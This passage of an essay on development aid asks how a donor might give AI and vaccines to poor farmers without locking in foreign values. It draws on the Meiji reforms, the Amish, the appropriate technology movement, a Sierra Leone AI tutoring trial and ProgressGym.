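The sceptic could still object that American warships had forced Japan to open its ports, and that foreign treaties stopped it from setting its own tariffs until 1911. Japan also had large cities and many people who could read, so it was much closer to the West than the farmers are to the donor. And only a small group of Japanese chose what to import. Villagers rioted in 1873 against one of those imports, conscription. The Civil Code of 1898 used a European form of law to extend family morals modelled on the samurai's to everyone else, giving the head of every household power over its members'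 marriages.

The Old Order Amish, a Christian farming people in North America, make such decisions on a scale closer to that of a village. In *The Riddle of Amish Culture*, the sociologist Donald Kraybill explains that each church district of a few dozen families has its own rules, which members reaffirm twice a year. Members care less about whether a device is modern than about how it would affect the family and the church. The Amish of Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, banned telephones from their homes around 1910 but later allowed shared ones in small sheds, where people could call a doctor but were unlikely to chat for hours. When dairies began to insist on refrigerated tanks in the 1960s, the bishops negotiated a deal in which farmers would cool the milk with diesel engines instead of mains electricity and the dairies would not collect on Sundays.

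The Amish can watch their neighbours use a tool for years before deciding whether to adopt it, which the farmers can't do. The Amish also depend on the society around them for engines and hospitals. A group's freedom to choose its tools can restrict its members. Amish children leave school at about 14, and baptised adults who break the rules may be shunned. Some who disagree about tools leave and form their own churches, as happened in Lancaster in 1966 over farm machinery.

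So there is a middle ground, at least for peoples strong enough to bargain. But in both cases the recipients protected themselves, so neither shows what a donor should do when the recipient is too weak to set terms.

### Help that does not take over

Ellerman (2025), in *External Assistance to Autonomy*, explains why it is difficult to help people and leave them free. The more directly a helper produces results, the more the helper's efforts replace the recipients' own. A helper can override the recipients' will by attaching instructions and rewards to the help, or undercut it by making it easier to stay in need. A donor that vaccinated only villages that let daughters choose their husbands would be overriding the villagers' will. A donor that staffed every clinic itself for forty years would be undercutting it, because few villagers would have much reason to learn the work. The villagers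 could end up equally dependent in either case, even though only the first donor meant to control them.

Ellerman's answer is indirect help, which he illustrates with an example from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby. A father with ten minutes to teach his child English words can explain a few of them or show the child how to use a dictionary. The child with the dictionary has learned no words after ten minutes, but can go on to learn far more than the father had time to explain.

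A child with measles can't wait for the village's first nurse to qualify. Ellerman accepts short-term relief but objects to relief that continues for so long that it rewards people for needing it. His advice applies better to the clinic than to the vaccines it gives, because people can't make themselves immune to measles through effort.

The dictionary is not perfectly neutral either, because somebody decided how to define "marriage". The problem is greater with an AI tutor, which also selects which question the child gets next.

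### Appropriate technology

The appropriate technology movement tried to build such help into the tools. Its best-known founder, the economist E. F. Schumacher, argued in *Small Is Beautiful* (1973) that poor countries could choose only between traditional tools costing about £1 per worker and modern ones costing about £1,000. He wanted engineers to design £100 tools that local people could afford, understand and repair.

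Blakeney (1987), in *Transfer of Technology and Developing Nations*, gives a similar reason to worry about imports. Companies had designed most of the available technology for rich countries' markets, prices and climates, so it was unlikely to suit other countries. The legal terms also favoured the sellers. In developing countries with patent systems, foreigners owned 84 per cent of the patents. Contracts often included "tie-ins", which obliged the buyer to take other goods from the same seller. From the 1970s, governments negotiated at the United Nations over a code of conduct for technology transfer. Developing countries wanted it to be binding, while rich Western countries wanted it to be voluntary. Blakeney thought they might soon agree, but governments never adopted the code.

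The movement had successes. Workshops in Bangladesh made and sold more than a million treadle pumps, which farmers work with their feet to irrigate fields. The Zimbabwe Bush Pump can keep working after losing some of its bolts, and its designer chose not to patent it.

But simple tools fail too. Around 2009, about a third of the handpumps in sub-Saharan Africa were out of order. Being able to repair a tool doesn't help if people don't think it is worth repairing. *Up in Smoke* (2016), by Hanna, Duflo and Greenstone, followed households in eastern India for up to four years after they received improved cooking stoves. In the first year the stoves reduced the smoke people breathed in, but the benefit then disappeared because households used them irregularly and did not maintain them.

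In *Appropriate or Underdeveloped Technology?* (1982), the economist Arghiri Emmanuel made the more basic objection that giving poor countries simpler tools would keep them poor. The farmers might say the same if a donor with strong AI offered them a better pump. "Appropriate" can easily mean whatever the donor thinks people like the farmers should have, so it matters who decides what is appropriate.

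### Features that keep choices open

Teaching people how a tool works before sending it protects them against dependence. Villagers who understand germs can boil their water and judge for themselves whether a vaccine is worth having. But textbooks may bring an outlook as well as facts, as Goulet warned about modern technology in general. Teaching is also slow. If the donor spent ten years training nurses before it sent any vaccine, about 50,000 children would die in the meantime, so it should send vaccines at once and train nurses as it goes.

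Starting with tools that people can give up limits the harm a mistake can do. But people may be free to give up a tool in theory and not in practice. If an AI has drawn up a village's irrigation schedule for thirty years, there may be nobody left who can do it by hand. The village could keep the skill alive by drawing up the schedule itself every fifth year, though this would waste some water.

Local repair protects people if the supplier leaves or raises its prices, but a village smith can't repair a computer chip. Local alteration lets people correct a design that doesn't suit them, as Japanese clockmakers did. It can also be dangerous, because a council that can retrain an AI can train it to favor the council.

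Having several suppliers makes a society less dependent on the outlook of any one of them. A young woman who asks one chatbot about her marriage can ask another for a second answer. But companies train their models on much the same text, and rival models may run on chips from a single manufacturer. A supplier can also limit the choice by requiring anyone who takes one of its products to take another.

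A trial period lets people learn from experience, but the result may depend on the voting rule when it ends. Suppose that after two years 40 per cent of adults vote to keep a tool, 35 per cent vote to remove it and the rest don't vote. The tool stays if removal requires a majority of all adults, but goes if renewal does. A donor worried about lock-in should prefer the rule that requires renewal. Even so, a two-year trial won't reveal an effect like the plough's, which built up over generations.

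If families or villages can refuse a tool, they protect themselves and preserve an example of life without it. Letting people refuse works well for chatbots but poorly for tools that affect everybody. Families that refuse a vaccine leave their neighbours less protected. A court can't exempt one side in a dispute, though an AI judge could hear only cases where both sides ask for it. Even then, a woman might agree because her uncles told her to.

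Finally, the donor can help people think a decision through by answering questions and paying for time away from the fields. This protects against haste and persuasive salesmen. Jasanoff observes that development planners often overlook the power contained in routine practices. Meetings have many of these, such as setting the agenda and choosing who speaks first, so a donor that runs the meetings could steer the decision without noticing. It would do better to bring in people from another society that has used the tool for ten years, including some who regret it, and to leave the room while they talk with the recipients.

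### Consenting to a tool that changes the chooser

None of these features guarantees that people can know what they are agreeing to. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), the American philosopher L. A. Paul discusses experiences that teach people something they could not have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. One of her examples is a chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it, and that no human could understand why. You can't imagine what it would be like, and their enthusiasm may only show that people enjoy being vampires once they have become vampires. Her everyday example is having a first child.

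The same problem affects the people who want to upload and lose their capacity for jealousy. Suppose 100 volunteers go first, and 95 later say they are glad. If a harmful change would have left only 30 glad, that is good evidence that the change wasn't harmful. But if losing jealousy makes people content whatever it does to their marriages, 95 would have been glad in either case, and their answers are no evidence at all. The village would learn more by checking things that contentment doesn't affect, such as whether the volunteers still notice when somebody is deceiving them. It could also restore their jealousy for a month and ask again.

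Paul suggests that a person can choose such an experience to find out what the new life is like. This is a reasonable basis for an adult's own decision, but it doesn't entitle a curious majority to impose the experience on everyone else. Critics reply that people can decide sensibly by looking at how others like them have fared. That works for parenthood, because billions of people have been parents and some say they regret it, but the first people to use a new tool have no earlier users to learn from.

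The villagers can still consent to a procedure. Before anyone changes, they could write down how many volunteers will go first, which results would make the village stop, and how long the next group must wait. Neighbours who have not changed would judge the results. They might be biased against anything strange, but the donor would not have designed their minds. If the change is irreversible, this procedure protects only the people who come after the volunteers.

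### Four ways of supplying AI

Countries that import AI today face milder versions of these problems. The simplest way to get AI is through a foreign company's service, which requires little more than a phone and an internet connection. The company keeps the model on its own computers, so it can change the model overnight or cut people off.

In June 2026, users lost access to Fable 5, then Anthropic's newest model. 凤凰网科技's *美国AI战略的悖论* (2026), a Chinese report based on the US outlet Axios, describes how the US government imposed export controls on the model after a disagreement over whether it was safe to deploy. Anthropic then withdrew access completely. An unnamed person in the technology industry told Axios that foreign customers would now be more inclined to think that Washington could switch off their AI at any time. Anthropic had a successor, Fable 5.2, on general release by November,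 but a village clinic that relied on such a model would have had to manage without it in the meantime.

Anyone who downloads an AI model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, can run it on suitable computers without the maker's permission. Nobody can recall the copy, and its owners can retrain it on their own examples. The model still has the leanings of its makers and of the text it learned from, and retraining may remove only some of them. The recipients would also have to find chips, electricity and people who know how to run it.

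A model trained locally from the start would carry the fewest foreign values, but the farmers have hardly any written text. If 10,000 of them each recorded an hour of speech a day for a year, at 150 words a minute, they would have about 33 billion words. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on some 15 trillion tokens, or word fragments, which is more than 300 times as much. A model trained only on the recordings would be far less capable, and it would reflect the people who had a spare hour each day to record. The farmers would do better to retrain a downloaded model on the recordings and accept that some of the foreign text will still influence it.

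States also help sell complete packages. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) created a programme to promote American AI abroad. Each package must include hardware, data systems, models, security and applications for uses such as education and farming. The order's stated purposes include getting American "standards, and governance models" adopted worldwide. When the programme opened for applications, a senior official hoped the world's AI infrastructure would be built on "American technology, standards, and values", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Begins Inaugural Call for Proposals* (2026).

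The U.S. Department of Commerce received 78 applications from groups of companies, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion* (2026). Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the department chose 33 of them in November and renamed the scheme American SI Exports, with "SI" standing for "Super Intelligence". American diplomats will offer the packages to foreign governments from a "menu".

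Few donors have said so openly that they want their tools to spread their values. But an official's hope is weak evidence of how the tools will affect users, and "values" in a press release may mean little more than a preference for American suppliers. The order's requirement that each proposal explain who will build, own and operate the data centres is more useful to the recipient, because a country that owns and runs its own data centres can replace the model they run. Since 30 November, companies have also been able to apply for support for single deals without offering the whole package, which should make it easier for buyers to mix suppliers.

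A state can also limit which kinds of access foreigners get. Suppose a country let foreigners use its newest models through websites and apps, but made companies ask permission before installing them on foreigners' own computers. Buyers abroad would be left with the access that the supplier can most easily cut off, though they would keep any weights they had already downloaded.

### What a trial in Sierra Leone measured

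Researchers can test how imported AI affects its users, and Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) describes a good example. Between October and December 2025, 1,763 students took part in a trial at 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. In half of the 48 mathematics classes, chosen at random, students spent some lessons working in pairs with a tutoring version of Gemini. The other classes had their usual lessons.

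The tutored classes gained 0.26 standard deviations in mathematics, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. The margin of error runs from 0.03 to 0.49, so the true gain could be very small or very large. Students who were already good at mathematics gained the most.

The AI tutoring trial described in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026) was in several respects a careful way to give. The education ministry supported it, parents consented, and local teachers planned the lessons. But Google replaced the model with a newer one partway through, on its normal schedule for updating the app. Teachers complained about power cuts and lost connections, and one wanted the tutor to show videos only when the instructor asked for them. Another said of Gemini, "I rely on this particular one." Ellerman would ask how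 those teachers would prepare their lessons if they lost access to it.

The researchers tested the students in mathematics and reading, sorted their conversations with the tutor by topic and teaching method, and interviewed teachers in groups, but they did not measure values. Conversations about mathematics accounted for 97 per cent of the messages, so the tutor had few chances to give moral advice.

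Gemini's way of teaching might still have affected what students think they owe a teacher. It asked guiding questions in 76 per cent of its messages and gave direct solutions in only 2 per cent. A child who gets used to working out reasons may begin to ask elders for them too. Many parents would be pleased, but a donor that prized obedience would have built a different tutor.

Asking both groups a few questions about respect for elders at the start and the end would have been an easy way to check. But if the answers were as imprecise as the mathematics results, the trial would probably have missed any shift much smaller than a quarter of a standard deviation. Even a clear shift would not have shown that students had picked up the designer's values, because every tutored class used the same company's model.

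### Models that follow moral change

A model that suits the farmers when it arrives may not suit their grandchildren. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues made an early attempt to deal with this in *ProgressGym* (2024). They trained 18 language models on text from the 13th to the 21st century to stand in for people of each period, and scored the models' values on 19 scales.

They then set AI systems three tasks. The first was to keep up as values changed from century to century, and the second was to anticipate the values of later centuries. In the third, the stand-ins also learned from the AI, so an AI that kept old values could hold people back. Some systems retrained on each century's preferences. Others extended the trend, so if approval of a practice had risen from 20 to 35 per cent, they would prepare for 50.

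In each comparison, either plain retraining or a more elaborate forecast beat the simplest way of extending the trend. The researchers call these results exploratory and found that the stand-ins reflected historical changes in values only weakly. Nearly all the documents were in English.

A deeper problem is that the second and third tasks reward an AI for matching the values of later centuries. The researchers say they assume nothing about the direction of moral progress, but this scoring treats whatever came later as better. An AI that helped a tolerant society prepare for an age of persecution would score well. An AI that learned about moral progress from English books might also lead the farmers through the donor society's moral history, which would be an especially thorough form of designer transmission. Tracking the farmers' current beliefs is a more modest and probably safer aim, but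 it doesn't help them notice their mistakes.

The project's lead author, Tianyi Qiu, later studied how chatbots and their users might reinforce each other's beliefs. That work describes a possible cause of lock-in but not a remedy, and Qiu and colleagues leave open how the process would interact with forces that encourage people to explore new ideas. For now, letting people replace a model is a more dependable safeguard than trusting the model to change with them.

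### Four packages for the farmers

The donor could offer the million farmers vaccines alone, or vaccines together with AI supplied in one of three ways.

| Package | What it contains | What would still work if the donor left | Main danger to the farmers' own trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Vaccines, cold stores and training for local nurses | Clinics, while the vaccine lasted or another supplier could be found | Dependence on the donor for vaccine |
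| Service | The clinic, plus a chatbot on the donor's computers | Only the clinic | One foreign adviser, which the donor can change at will |
| Workshop | The clinic, plus two downloadable models from different makers, local computers and trained engineers | The clinic and, until the chips wore out, both models | Capture by whoever controls the computers |
| Full stack | The clinic, plus the donor's AI in the courts and an uploading machine | Perhaps everything, including a court AI that nobody could remove | Permanent rule by the donor's values or by the council |

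All four packages include the vaccines, which save about 5,000 children a year, so the case for including the AI depends on how many more lives it would save. Suppose it would help nurses with diagnoses and so save another 500 lives a year, or 25,000 over fifty years. In the break-even calculation, with the trajectory worth ten million lives, that benefit would justify adding at most a quarter of a percentage point to the risk of lock-in, a tenth of what the vaccines alone could justify.

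The donor should therefore open the clinics straight away. They hardly threaten the farmers' freedom to choose their own course, and some of the children they save will grow up to take part in choosing it. The service could help nurses with diagnoses for a few years, provided the clinics could manage without it and it gave no advice about marriage or the law. The workshop could follow once local engineers could run it, with a vote every two years on whether to renew it. The full stack fails nearly every test, because it comes from one supplier, nobody could try it and then give it up, and the women who oppose the court AI could not refuse it.

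Even the workshop is not neutral, because the donor has to choose who gets the computers. If the donor installed them all in the council's hall, the twelve councillors could retrain the models to support their marriage law. The donor could instead give a set of computers to every district and another to the women who oppose the law, but it would then be taking sides, as the missionaries did when they gave hatchets to women and young men.
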